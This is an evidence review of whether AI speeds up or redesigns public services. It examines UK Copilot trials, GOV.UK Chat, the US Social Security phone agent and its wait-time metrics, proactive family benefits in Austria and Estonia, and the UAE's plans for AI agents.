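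*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes how American factories switched from steam to electric power. Steam-powered factories drove their machines through long rotating shafts and belts. Many owners first installed electric motors that each turned a section of shaft, which left the building and the flow of work much the same. Later they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order the work needed them, in lighter single-storey buildings, and change one department without shutting down the whole plant. After about three decades of growth below 1% a year, manufacturing productivity grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

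David and Wright think the delay happened largely because replacing factories that still worked didn't pay. Much cheaper electricity also contributed to the boom, as did a sharp rise in wages after mass immigration from Europe ended. The history supports the idea that large gains can depend on reorganisation, but it doesn't show that every owner who kept the old shafts made a mistake. A benefits agency with a working database may have similarly good reasons to wait.

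Research on companies' use of computers suggests the same thing. Kraemer and King (2003) report in *Information Technology and Administrative Reform* that computers made companies more productive, and that Brynjolfsson and Hitt linked most of those gains to changes in how the companies did business.

### Why agencies keep their old steps

Governments have been less willing to reorganise. Kraemer and King studied computers in organisations for 35 years and concluded that governments mostly use them to reinforce their existing structures. Dutton found this in 42 American cities, where computer systems tended to strengthen whoever already held power, whether elected politicians or professional administrators.

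Kraemer and King argue that managers understand the technology well and use it for their own purposes, such as tighter control of budgets. Few managers would use it to abolish their own department. In the 1970s, for example, American reformers spent heavily on building shared information systems to join up local social services. The local agencies saw no benefit for themselves, and the systems disappeared along with the reform.

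This makes it more plausible that governments often use AI to speed up old procedures. It is also awkward for Accenture, because it suggests that buying technology will not lead to redesign, and that someone with authority over several agencies has to want the change first. Most of the evidence is American and from before the internet, though, and Kraemer and King complained that few researchers had studied the question since.

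Recent research on AI finds a similar gap between individuals and organisations. *Faster than the Team, Faster than the Customer* (2026) is based on interviews with product owners, who turn customers' needs into tasks for software developers. AI made them more productive, but their teams' procedures stayed largely the same, and progress was limited more often by customers' readiness than by the tool. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) warns that an apparent gain may just be work that has moved elsewhere, and that the time people spend checking AI's output should be counted. It also notes that few researchers have worked out how to carry out a redesign. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) argues that faster AI agents may even make an organisation's coordination problems harder.

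None of these three works is about public services, and much of their argument is conceptual. They explain why a faster official might not make an agency faster, but they don't show that redesign would solve the problem.

### The case for gradual change

There is a serious case against Sisto and colleagues' claim that incremental change in how public agencies approach digital transformation is "no longer viable".

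Many steps that look like waste are there to protect someone. The three weeks in which neighbours can object to a building permit make the applicant wait, but they may be the neighbours' only chance to be heard. Holding a hearing before stopping a benefit is slow, but it can keep a family from losing its income by mistake. Hammer suggested asking whether a manager really needs to sign every purchase request or only those above $500. A company's owners bear the loss if the answer is wrong, but in a government the signature may be there to prevent corruption, and the law may require it. If it does, the agency needs new legislation to remove the step, while it can buy software to speed it up this year.

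Governments also can't risk failure in the way companies can. Kraemer and King point out that markets encourage radical innovation partly by destroying the firms that get it wrong, and that people who depend on public services would suffer badly if those services failed in the same way. Customers of a new online shop can go elsewhere if it collapses, but claimants have no alternative if a new benefits system does.

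Some large redesigns of public services have failed badly. In 2004 the British government began FiReControl, a project to replace the 46 local control rooms that handled emergency calls for England's fire services with nine regional centres sharing one computer system. It cancelled the project in December 2010, before any of the objectives had been achieved. The National Audit Office estimated that the project had wasted at least £469 million. It blamed, among other things, a lack of support from the local fire services, which resembles what happened to the American social services reform. One case can't show how often redesign fails, and computer projects that don't change procedures fail too. But a project that changes who does what needs more people to cooperate, so it can fail in more ways.

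Small changes are easier to reverse, and the agency can learn from each one before making the next. An agency could let the approving official see drafts earlier, then drop a document that nobody reads, then start a simple queue for easy cases. If one change goes wrong, the agency can undo it within a week.

Gradual change can make the old procedure harder to remove. An agency that has bought a chatbot to explain a form, software to read it and a dashboard to count submissions has three more reasons to keep the form. Small improvements inside one office are also unlikely to connect two agencies' databases.

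However, a government can redesign a service gradually. Loch separates Hammer's ideas about how to arrange work from the advice to change everything at once, and one can accept the ideas without the advice. A government could pay child benefit from the birth register in one region, keep the form for everyone else, and compare the errors after a year. This seems better than launching nationally or spending another decade making forms faster, at least where the law allows the two systems to run side by side.

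### The same pattern in companies

Companies have far fewer legal constraints, yet they report much the same problem. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) presents a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey of 1,719 people, mostly from businesses. Eighty percent said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% said it had added to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier.

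McKinsey's figures also seem to support redesign. The firm classed 92 respondents as "high performers" because they attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and described its value as significant. Nearly three-quarters of them said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the other 1,429 respondents.

About 68 high performers and 357 other organisations reported a redesign, so about one in six of those that had redesigned was a high performer, compared with about one in 45 of those that had not. Redesign and success went together, but most organisations that redesigned did not get the large gains. Good management could explain both redesign and success, as it could with training and success in Accenture's surveys.

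Accenture's own research shows a similar pattern in British workplaces. In *Widespread AI Adoption in the UK Has Yet to Scale into Productivity* (2026), around a quarter of 1,891 employees said their team had restructured a major process around AI. The company's published surveys of public employees do not include such a question.

At the Accenture-sponsored event that Lichtenberg covered, Marc Warner, Accenture's global chief technology officer, said the number of processes in large companies or governments "truly reinvented with AI at the absolute core" was close to zero. That is hard to reconcile with a quarter of employees reporting a restructured process, unless "reinvented" means something far more drastic than "restructured".

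If companies have the same trouble, then bureaucracy and old laws can't fully explain weak results in government. People can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, but changing a process means negotiating with everyone involved. Warner called such efforts "politics projects".

The company surveys show that organisations struggle to turn individual gains into financial ones, but flat profits are not quite the same as dissatisfied residents. If every bank uses AI to answer customers faster, competition may pass the benefit on to customers and leave profits where they were. The surveys therefore provide little evidence about whether the people these organisations serve are better off. If Warner is right, there are also still very few processes rebuilt around AI to compare with the old ones.

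## What trials of AI in government work measured

An agency can find out what an AI tool changes by giving it to some people and comparing them with others who don't have it. Few governments do this, and the OECD's *Generative AI experimentation in government* calls monitoring and evaluation a critical weakness. Most of the trials below gave staff an assistant for work they already did, so they tested whether it sped up that work. Most measured employees' time rather than residents' time.

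### Three evaluations of one office assistant

From October to December 2024, the British government gave 20,000 employees in 12 organisations licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an AI assistant that drafts text, summarises meetings and searches documents in Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. The Government Digital Service, which organised the trial, reported in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) that staff saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year.

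The 26 minutes came from staff estimates. Near the end of the trial, staff chose a range for the time they saved each day, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. Analysts used the middle of each range and counted "more than an hour" as 60 minutes. The trial had no comparison group. Just over a third of licence holders (7,115) answered, and only 2% of them had never used Copilot, whereas about a fifth of all licence holders had not used it in the previous month. If everyone who didn't answer had saved nothing, the average across all 20,000 would be about nine minutes a day. That assumption is surely too pessimistic, but it shows how much the result depends on who replied.

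The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, asked participants for more detail. According to *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), it gave about 70% of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. It then asked the licence holders to keep a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The department received 300 usable diaries.

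The department also counted time as a loss if an employee threw away what Copilot produced, or did the task only because Copilot was there. This cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of 0.5 hours. The rule can undercount benefits, because a summary of a meeting that nobody would otherwise have written up may still be useful.

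The department then watched 11 employees do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst who did not know which employees had used Copilot scored the work from 1 to 5.

| Task | Saving per task in the diaries, after corrections | Observed time with Copilot | Observed time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising research or reports | 0.8 hours | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
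| Writing emails | 0.2 hours | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 0 | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Data analysis | 0.6 hours | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

With so few people, one fast or careless employee could change any of these results. Still, the email results suggest that people overestimate their savings. In the diaries, they reported saving about 12 minutes per email, but the observed employees without Copilot needed less than eight minutes for an entire email, though the real emails may have been longer than the test ones.

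The department's usage records also make a saving of 26 minutes a day look high. Licence holders used Copilot an average of 72 times over 63 working days, so each use would have had to save about 23 minutes. Copilot might save that much time by summarising a long meeting, but not by helping with an email.

The department found no robust evidence that the time savings made it more productive. The evaluators say that productivity was not a key aim and that they collected little data on it, so the finding does not prove that Copilot failed. Their main evidence was that six colleagues without licences had noticed no improvement. Some Copilot users said they put the time they saved into more strategic work, and others went to training sessions or took a walk at lunchtime.

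The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, added a proper comparison group. For *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), it surveyed 1,716 staff with Copilot and 2,535 without about eight routine tasks. The unadjusted difference was 10 minutes a day in favour of Copilot, and adjusting for grade, age, type of job and similar characteristics hardly changed it. When the department also adjusted for people's interest in AI, the estimate rose to 19 minutes, which became the headline figure.

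The department argues that people who like AI may spend longer on such tasks anyway, which would hide part of the saving. But it measured their interest in AI only after they had used Copilot for months. If the trial turned some indifferent employees into enthusiasts, the adjustment compares them with people who were keen on AI all along, and it is unclear whether that raises or lowers the estimate. The department acknowledges this problem. The safest reading is a saving of 10 to 19 minutes.

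It is also doubtful that the 19 minutes are a daily total. The department gives separate estimates for the eight tasks, from 9 minutes for summarising meetings to 26 for searching. These average 19 minutes but add up to 155, about a third of a working day, and only 30% of Copilot users said they saved even one hour a day. The definition doesn't settle this, because the department describes the measure once as time saved and once as time spent. Only time spent makes sense for people who had no Copilot.

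### Why the three reached different conclusions

The evaluations' results differ partly because they calculated time savings differently. The Department for Work and Pensions used the bottom of each range, so an answer of "15 to 30 minutes" counted as 15 minutes. The Government Digital Service's method would have counted it as 22.5. Of the three evaluations, only the Department for Business and Trade's subtracted wasted work. Its diaries showed a loss of 0.6 hours per task for scheduling meetings, based on only 14 cases, while the Department for Work and Pensions estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day.

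The three trials also measured different things. The Government Digital Service examined whether staff felt they saved time, and they did. The Department for Business and Trade also examined whether its work as a whole had improved, but had little evidence to judge by. None of the trials counted finished work, such as benefit decisions made or letters answered per week.

These trials also could not have shown much benefit to claimants. The Department for Work and Pensions gave Copilot only to head-office staff, so nobody in its jobcentres had it. Of the users who saved time, 89% spent it on other work. Claimants would benefit only if that work included tasks that were delaying their cases.

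The results are some evidence against the idea that AI tools demoralise staff, which is one possible explanation for the fall in empowerment that Accenture reported. After all adjustments, Copilot users at the Department for Work and Pensions rated their job satisfaction 0.56 points higher than non-users on a seven-point scale, and the quality of their work 0.49 points higher. The keenest people were probably the most likely to get a licence, so Copilot may account for only part of these differences.

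Programmers seem to save more time than office staff. In another British trial, more than 1,000 developers across 50 departments used AI to help write code and saved almost an hour a day, according to *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*.

### What randomised trials add

In a randomised trial, the tool is assigned at random, so enthusiasts are unlikely to be concentrated in one group. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) reports on such a trial with more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms. Workers with access to Copilot spent 12 fewer minutes a week reading email, a 7% reduction. They saved more time on creating documents, but Copilot had no effect on time spent in meetings.

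The Department for Work and Pensions estimated that Copilot saved 25 minutes a day on writing emails, or about two hours a week, which is about ten times the 12 minutes saved on reading them. So large a gap is a good reason to distrust savings that people estimate themselves, even though writing emails is a different task from reading them and the 12 minutes is an average that includes workers who had access to the tool but may seldom have used it.

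The Central Bank of Ireland ran a randomised trial of generative AI in a public body. Its researchers registered the trial in advance in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2024), which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The results appear in a 2025 paper with the same title. Participants did one task that required understanding documents and one that required analysing data. On the documents task, people with generative AI worked 34% faster, and human graders scored their work 17% higher. On the data task, their scores were 12% lower and they were not significantly faster.

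This matches the Department for Business and Trade's findings with 11 employees, where AI helped them summarise text but made their work with data worse. An agency that gives everybody the same assistant may therefore gain in one office and lose in another. In the Irish trial, people who had scored in the lower half gained the most, though the better performers also became much faster.

Both studies are from 2024, and the tools have improved greatly since then, so the poor results on data may be out of date. The savings on text are more likely to have grown than shrunk.

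An experiment with judges in Pakistan came closer to measuring what the public gets. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* describes how Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) gave judges an assistant called JudgeGPT. Backlogs fell, but most of the gains disappeared for judges who had no training in using it. Trained judges were more likely to decide the case themselves and use the AI only to write up their reasons. Judges asked the AI to weigh up a decision or draft reasoning on its own in only about a fifth of all requests.

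This speeds up the old procedure without changing it, since the same judge still decides the same case by the same steps. The result is evidence against the strong claim that AI in an old procedure can't help the people waiting. A smaller backlog means that some of them got a judgment sooner, as one would expect where the judge's time is the bottleneck. The experiment also supports Accenture's November explanation, that AI needs training, much better than anything in Accenture's own surveys does. But it covers only one court system, where queues are probably far longer than at a passport office in Luxembourg.

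### GOV.UK Chat

Residents can also use AI directly. GOV.UK Chat, a British government chatbot, answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and other services using only the guidance on the government's website. The Government Digital Service launched it in the GOV.UK phone app in May 2026 (*Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). The chatbot helps residents find out what to do faster, but it doesn't carry out the steps for them.

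In two pilots before the launch, more than 10,000 people asked GOV.UK Chat about 26,000 questions. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), from the Government Digital Service, reports that accuracy rose from 76% at the first measurement to 90%. Experts and automated tools counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published guidance, so many of the failures were incomplete rather than false. The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% refers to the questions it answered, about 79% of the questions within its scope got an accurate answer.

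The satisfaction figures are much less solid. The Government Digital Service writes that 73% of app users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied with it, but these percentages appear to come from just 45 people (they match 33 and 29 out of 45). Even if those 45 were typical of the 641 people who tried the app version, the margin of error would be about 14 points either way. An earlier prototype scored nearly 70% for usefulness in 2023, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The chatbot became much more accurate, but there is no sign yet that people find it much more useful.

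In one test, the team showed 144 people answers at four speeds and found that they were more satisfied when answers came faster. An answer took 10.7 seconds on average. The Government Digital Service says this still saves users time, but it doesn't report how long people take to find the same answer on the website. Some users also wanted an adviser who could look at their own records.

*The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports an independent test by LITRG, a British group that works on tax for people on low incomes. The chatbot answered some common tax questions well, but it also wrote that someone who gave a house to their sister would owe no capital gains tax, which can be badly wrong. Asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay a winter heating payment, it answered "No", although other income could take that person over the £35,000 limit. The answer mentioned the limit further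 down, where a hurried reader might miss it.

LITRG judged accuracy on tax questions to be below 90%, based on a small sample. An overall accuracy rate can hide this weakness, because a chatbot can answer nearly all passport questions correctly but do badly when the answer depends on details the person didn't think to mention. A wrong answer about tax can also cost someone far more than a wrong answer about passport photos.

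One aim of the chatbot is to reduce calls to government helplines, which get more than 100,000 a day. It is too early to expect a large drop. Ross Martin's *Official government AI chatbot to answer tax queries* reports that just over 7,800 people had asked it about 15,000 questions after its first release in the app in March 2026. Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users by the May launch. Some pilot users said the chatbot had saved them a phone call. The government could measure how many calls it prevents by offering it to a random half of app users and comparing how often each half rings a helpline.

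### The Social Security telephone agent

The US Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits, has used AI on a much larger scale. In April 2025 it put an AI agent on its national phone line to greet callers and answer common questions. The agency says its phone service has improved greatly since then, but this is disputed, mostly because people disagree about how to measure it.

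The agency's preferred measure is the "average speed of answer". Callers who face a wait of more than five minutes can ask for a callback, and the agency counts everyone who accepts as having waited zero minutes. The agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, also worked out how long people waited on hold and how long they waited for callbacks. SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025) gives all three:

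| Average wait | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer | 13 minutes | 30 minutes | 7 minutes |
| On hold, for those who declined a callback | 51 minutes | 100 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Until the callback, for those who accepted | 109 minutes | 152 minutes | 62 minutes |

All three measures fell, so the improvement was real. But callers who reached an employee in September 2025 typically either held for about 19 minutes or waited about an hour for a callback, rather than waiting seven minutes. In June, the average speed of answer was 13.3 minutes, while people on hold waited 64.5 minutes. That average would result if about one caller in five held and the other four were counted as waiting zero minutes.

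Both sides claimed the audit supported them. In *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security*, the Social Security Administration correctly stressed that the auditors had found its published figures accurate. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had requested the audit, told Nextgov/FCW for *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) that the agency's chief, Frank Bisignano, had lied about wait times. He and the agency had used "wait time" and "average speed of answer" as if they meant the same thing, so a correctly calculated figure could still mislead callers.

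About 25 million calls that year ended without service because people gave up, missed the callback, never got one or found all lines busy. The averages exclude these calls. Star Tribune's *Social Security pulls field office staff to answer overwhelmed phone line* reports that the agency stopped publishing its call wait times for part of 2025, and that Bisignano told lawmakers such numbers might discourage people from calling.

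#### How much was due to AI

Automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month in the 2025 fiscal year, which ended in September, up from about 300,000 the year before. The agency served 68 million callers in total, an increase of 65%. The audit's figures imply that the entire increase came from automation, because employees served about 33 million callers in 2025, down from roughly 38 million in 2024.

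Some of the reported growth in automated calls may come from how the agency counted them. Until April 2025 it counted each automated response as a call, so a caller who got three responses could count as three calls. It is unclear whether the audit's yearly totals remove this error. In September 2025, after the correction, automation handled 1.6 million of about 5.1 million calls, according to AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*.

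The shorter waits seem to have had more to do with added staff than with the AI agent. The agent had been answering calls since April, but in June the average speed of answer was still about what it had been the previous October. In July the agency began moving about 1,000 field office employees a day onto the phone line, and the average fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 within a month. The AI agent presumably helped by keeping simple questions out of the queue. The field office employees could not serve visitors on the days they answered phones, and the auditors didn't check whether visitors waited longer as a result.

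#### Handled is not resolved

A call counts as "handled" by automation if it ends without the caller speaking to an employee, even if the caller hung up without getting an answer. The agency reports that 87% of people who answered its survey after a call had their problem resolved on first contact, but it offers that survey only to callers who spoke to an employee. People who dealt only with the AI can leave comments on the website, though probably few do. The reported figures therefore don't show whether the AI agent works.

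AARP, an organisation for older Americans, called the line about 25 times and found that the AI agent struggled with basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors. When AARP asked it twice how to estimate a benefit, it referred the caller to the website both times. A legal aid lawyer in Philadelphia told AARP that the AI agent had improved dramatically since its launch, but that it sometimes treated a question as answered and cut the caller off. Such a call might well count as handled. AARP says its test was unscientific, and a lawyer hears mainly from people with problems.

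In a July 2025 letter, four senators complained about the AI system (Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren, 2025). They also cited press reports that another AI program had slowed the processing of retirement claims by 25%.

The agency's figures for 2026 are better still. *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026*, a news report from October 2026, gives an average speed of answer of 5.6 minutes, down almost 80% from 28 minutes in 2024, with automation handling 40% of calls. In the Office of Rep. Larson's *Social Security chief touts customer service metrics*, Bisignano claims a fall of 89%, from 42 minutes to under five. The percentages differ mostly because 42 minutes was the average for the worst month of the 2024 fiscal year, while 28 was the average for the full year. If the agency still counts callback waits as zero, both figures make its performance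 look better than it was.

In ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026), critics told the Associated Press that temporary staff moves had produced the gains and that bottlenecks had only shifted elsewhere. The Social Security Administration's figures are partial evidence against this criticism. It reports that waits at field offices fell by more than 30% between 2024 and 2026, and that an initial disability claim took 40 days less. But the agency changed its staffing, phone system and website in the same period, so nobody can say how much of the 40-day reduction was due to AI.

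### What nobody compared

None of these trials and evaluations compared a sped-up service with a redesigned one, which is the comparison most needed to test Accenture's argument. In the British trials, all the staff kept their old procedures, and the two public assistants both help people through a service that already exists. The evidence shows that speeding up a service saves minutes on some tasks and can shorten a backlog, but not that redesigning it would have done better with the same money.

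A government could fill this gap by paying child benefit from the birth register in some districts, chosen at random, and providing a chatbot for the form in the others. It would then need to count how many eligible families in each group had been paid after three months.

These trials didn't test Accenture's advice on transparency either. None measured whether an explanation, a human reviewer or an algorithm register makes people trust government AI more. The closest is the user research on GOV.UK Chat, in which people said they liked links that let them check an answer at its source, but the Government Digital Service reports no comparison with people who didn't get the links.

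A benefits agency that uses software to help decide claims could test this cheaply. It could send half the claimants its usual letter and the other half a letter that lists the facts that affected the decision, names the software and gives the phone number of an official who can review the decision. It could then compare how much the two groups trust the agency, and it should also compare how many people appeal and how many of them win. A clear explanation of a wrong decision ought to lower trust in that decision, so an agency that measured only trust would record the explanation as a failure.

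## Cases of redesigned services, successful and failed

No trial has compared a redesigned service with a sped-up one, so the best evidence on redesign comes from services that governments have already changed. These cases can prove that a design is possible or show where it fails. They can't show how often redesign works, because agencies publicise their successes and inquiries investigate disasters, but few people write up reforms that partly worked.

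### Austria's family allowance

Austria has handled family allowance the way Anglada recommends since May 2015. Parents used to apply at the local tax office with the birth certificate, proof of citizenship, a social security number and bank details, according to SCOOP4C (2017), a European project on services that ask people for each fact only once. Now they only register the birth. The civil registry office notifies the social insurance agency, which issues the child's social security number and sends it to the tax authority. The tax authority then pays the allowance (SCOOP4C, 2017).

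Software checks the residence and social insurance registers. If something is missing, such as a bank account, the software sends the parents a letter asking for it. Austria amended its 1967 family benefits law in 2015 to make this possible. The process doesn't require AI, because a computer compares the records with a catalogue of rules that the families ministry supplied.

SCOOP4C's slides note that the local tax offices "lost their role" in the process. According to Kraemer and King, agencies usually resist this kind of loss. It may have helped that the tax offices belong to the finance ministry, so the ministry that gave up the work also kept the savings.

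Austria introduced an application-free family allowance despite its old software. *Familienbeihilfe*, a 2018 report by the Rechnungshof, Austria's court of audit, describes a main family allowance system that dated from 1993 and couldn't compare its records with other databases. The government had been starting and abandoning projects to replace it since 2003. In November 2014 the government brought the application-free part forward as a separate program, which went live six months later.

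The auditors, who are independent of the ministries, are also the best source on results. They found that in 2016 the finance ministry handled about 60% of registered births without any contact with the parents. They also give a figure of about 84,000 cases, which must be all registered births, because Austria had only about 88,000 births that year. So about 50,000 families had nothing to do, and about 34,000 had some contact with the authorities, even if only to send a bank account number. The auditors accepted that the service had removed manual checks and made things easier for parents and officials.

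The Austrian Federal Ministry of Finance's *Automatic Family Allowances without Application* forecasts that citizens will save 39,000 hours a year. That is about 29 minutes for each of the 80,000 families it mentions, which is believable for a form and a trip to the tax office. But the ministry gives no figure for how soon after the birth the money arrives, which is probably what new parents notice most.

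#### Stopping a payment

A proactive service also has to stop paying when entitlement ends, and the auditors were much more critical of this part. Once the allowance had started, tax offices usually didn't check again for 18 years for Austrian families living in Austria. The auditors found signs of a wrong payment in three of 53 cases drawn at random from three tax offices. In one, the child had not been registered in Austria since 2009, but payments of the allowance, worth €197.20 a month in 2016, continued. In another, the family was probably getting about €39 a month too little.

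The application-free procedure caused none of these errors. The first case began with a grant from 2002, and the other two involved parents who had started or stopped working in Hungary. But when the state pays more families without contact, fewer officials look at a file, so later checks matter more. By law the state can usually reclaim only five years of overpayments. The government later linked more registers to the allowance, including those of schools and universities, within a budget of €1.391 million, according to EIPA's *The Once-Only Principle in the Family Allowance*.

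Linked registers stop helping when a family has ties abroad. Austrian tax offices had no access to foreign databases. Foreign authorities often took months to return a paper form, and some never did. Caseworkers used translation software to read foreign-language documents. AI could speed up the reading now, but it can't retrieve a form from an office in another country.

#### A sped-up benefit in the same country

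Austria's childcare allowance comes close to providing the missing comparison. Parents of small children must still apply for this payment, which is separate from the family allowance. The government connected the software for the two payments, so a computer now checks one of the conditions automatically, which is speeding up processing. The Rechnungshof's *Presseinformation zum Bericht „Leistungen nach dem Kinderbetreuungsgeldgesetz; Follow-up-Überprüfung“* (2024) reports that the average processing time at the main health insurer, which handles these claims, fell from 61 days in 2017 to 59 in 2021. In Vienna, even claims with no foreign element took 80 days.

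This seems to illustrate Accenture's argument well, but it is weak evidence for it. The childcare allowance has more conditions than the family allowance, including proof of medical examinations. The insurer also went through a merger and a pandemic between the two measurements. A better test may come soon, because the government planned to supply the examination records automatically for children born from January 2026. If most parents no longer have to send proof and the average then falls to 30 days, the removal of that step will be a plausible explanation.

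### Estonia's family benefits

Estonia's Social Insurance Board launched a similar service in October 2019. Every night its software checks the population register for new births, then collects the parents' income and employment data from the tax authority and other data from other registers. It calculates the benefits and emails the parents to congratulate them. The parents log in to a prefilled offer, change the bank account or leave a benefit to the other parent if they wish, and confirm the offer.

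Parents therefore still have to take one step, although the board calls the service "100% proactive". The board defends this step by saying that only the family knows which parent should take which benefit. But a parent who overlooks the email gets nothing until they notice it, whereas an Austrian parent with complete records gets the money automatically.

According to the board's own account in the OECD's *Pro-active Family Benefits* (2019), 97% of parents already applied before the change. Paying from the birth register could therefore have reached at most another 3% of parents, and the main gain was less paperwork. The gain in reach should be larger for benefits that many people don't know about, but eligibility for those often depends on facts that are harder to find in a register than a birth.

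The board also reports that the work per application fell from two hours to 30 seconds, but the two hours include officials' time, while the 30 seconds are how long a parent takes to confirm. The board gives an average rating of 9.8 out of 10 but not the number of people who gave ratings. Nortal, an IT company that sells such systems, reports a satisfaction rate of 91% and says officials now have 88% fewer direct contacts with customers each month. None of these figures comes from an auditor. The direction of change they show is probably right, since it is hard to see how a prefilled offer could take longer than the old forms.

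The state makes the offer only to parents of children born in Estonia who meet all the conditions, according to Global Estonian's *How can I apply for family benefits and what documents are required*. Everyone else can still apply online, by post or at an office. The service also covers only national benefits. Parents in Tallinn must apply for the city's own birth allowance within six months, according to West Tallinn Central Hospital. A parent who has just received the state's money without asking could easily assume that the city's will arrive the same way.

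Estonian law, as published in the official gazette Riigi Teataja, also covers stillbirth. The board verifies the stillbirth with data from the health information system, then tells the parent about the right to a childbirth allowance and parental benefit. This spares grieving people an application. The board writes that its software drops the congratulation when something has gone wrong, but if the health record came a day late, a grieving parent could still receive it, which would be very cruel.

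Neither Austria nor Estonia needed AI to provide proactive services. They needed linked registers, a law and an agency willing to act first. Nortal says such services are highly complex and need lasting political support. The support does seem necessary, but the work may be less complex than Nortal suggests, since Austria needed only about six months for its first version once the registers existed.

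### Singapore's life events

Singapore changed less of the procedure. In 2018 its government technology agency, GovTech, launched Moments of Life, later renamed LifeSG, an app that groups services around events such as having a child. Parents can register a birth and apply for the Baby Bonus, a cash gift with savings support, in one process. Another system, Myinfo, fills in personal details that the government already has. GovTech estimates that the combined process takes 15 minutes instead of an hour.

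Singapore's LifeSG has removed duplicate forms for parents, but they still have to start the application themselves. The Public Sector (Governance) Act of 2018 gave the government a legal basis for sharing data between agencies and made it a crime for officials to misuse the data. Prefilled forms don't need AI. LifeSG is close to the "digital front door" that Sisto and colleagues recommend, but the agencies behind any such service may work just as they did before.

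### The Gulf services behind the ranking

The Gulf services that score well in Accenture's ranking are more ambitious than these, but there is much less evidence for them. Anglada's leading example was the UAE's Ministry of Possibilities, a "virtual" ministry with no minister, set up in 2019. He told Alzaabi that it had shown how to deliver services before citizens ask for them, but he named no such service, and the only results he gave were residents' opinions.

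Abu Dhabi's AutoGov is part of TAMM, the emirate's app for public services. It renews licences, pays utility bills and schedules routine health appointments in the background, according to preferences the user sets. The Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement (2025) announced it in October 2025 as the first of its kind in the world. The announcement says TAMM has over 1,100 services from more than 90 public and private partners, but gives no figures on how many people use AutoGov, how much time it saves them or how often it renews something they no longer want.

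AutoGov counts as redesign under the definition used here because the resident no longer starts the renewal, but the licence still has to be renewed. Abu Dhabi could instead make some licences valid until something changes, which would take no AI and would also help people who don't use the app. It may have reasons not to, such as the renewal fees. Banks have offered automatic bill payment through direct debits for decades. AI might add something when a case isn't routine, for example by flagging a water bill that is four times the usual amount and checking with the resident before paying it.

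The UAE's federal programme to cut bureaucracy fits Accenture's argument better, because it aims at the procedures themselves. The government launched it in November 2023 with a target of abolishing 2,000 procedures within a year. It later announced that it had abolished more than 4,000 and was saving people 12 million hours. These are official totals, and the count of procedures is easy to inflate, because a ministry that merges three forms into one longer form can report two abolished. Outsiders could check the totals if the government published a list of the old and new steps for each service.

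#### Half the government in two years

In April 2026 the UAE's cabinet set a target of moving 50% of government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. The plan, announced in Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, includes redesigning policies and procedures as well as automating them. Mohammad Al Gergawi, who chairs the World Governments Summit, also chairs the taskforce in charge. At the same meeting the cabinet approved a policy of collecting data once and sharing it between agencies. Judging by Austria and Estonia, residents may well gain more from that policy than from the agents.

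The government launched the programme's first four agents in May to work on procurement, tax auditing, customer happiness and technical support. In June, 50 federal entities began 90-day sprints to build their own, according to Middle East AI News. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that the cabinet approved a full strategy in November and that 17 technology partners joined a shared platform two days later. Mira, an assistant for the public, is due in March 2027 (Saseendran, 2026, *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*).

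So far these are targets and launches, and one target is hard to interpret. The strategy aims to improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%. If 80% of decisions are correct now, a 90% increase would make 152% of them correct, which is impossible. The target makes sense if it means 90% fewer errors, which would raise accuracy from 80% to 98%, but someone would first have to measure the current error rate.

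The incentives are more worrying, because the cabinet will judge ministers and directors partly on how fast they adopt the new standards. That rewards adoption, which Accenture says is not enough, and gives directors a good reason to add an AI agent to an old procedure and count that as adoption. The strategy also has a target closer to what residents care about: cutting the time for completing government operations by at least half. If an independent auditor published those times for each service before and after, the UAE could provide much better evidence on redesign than anyone has now.

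### Accenture's contact-centre case

Accenture's own evidence has similar gaps. Sisto and colleagues report that the welfare agency went from over 20 contact centres to one and that its rate of abandoned calls fell by 23%. They don't name the agency or the country, or give dates, a starting rate or a comparison with a similar agency. A 23% fall could be a major improvement, from 30% of callers giving up to 23%, or one that callers would find hard to notice, from 5% to just under 4%.

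The other figures are hard to reconcile. The new virtual assistant was to manage over two million conversations, while the system automatically routed 30,000 calls. If those 30,000 are the "nearly 90%" of calls that speech recognition routes, there were only about 34,000 calls in total, so the conversation and call figures must cover very different periods or channels.

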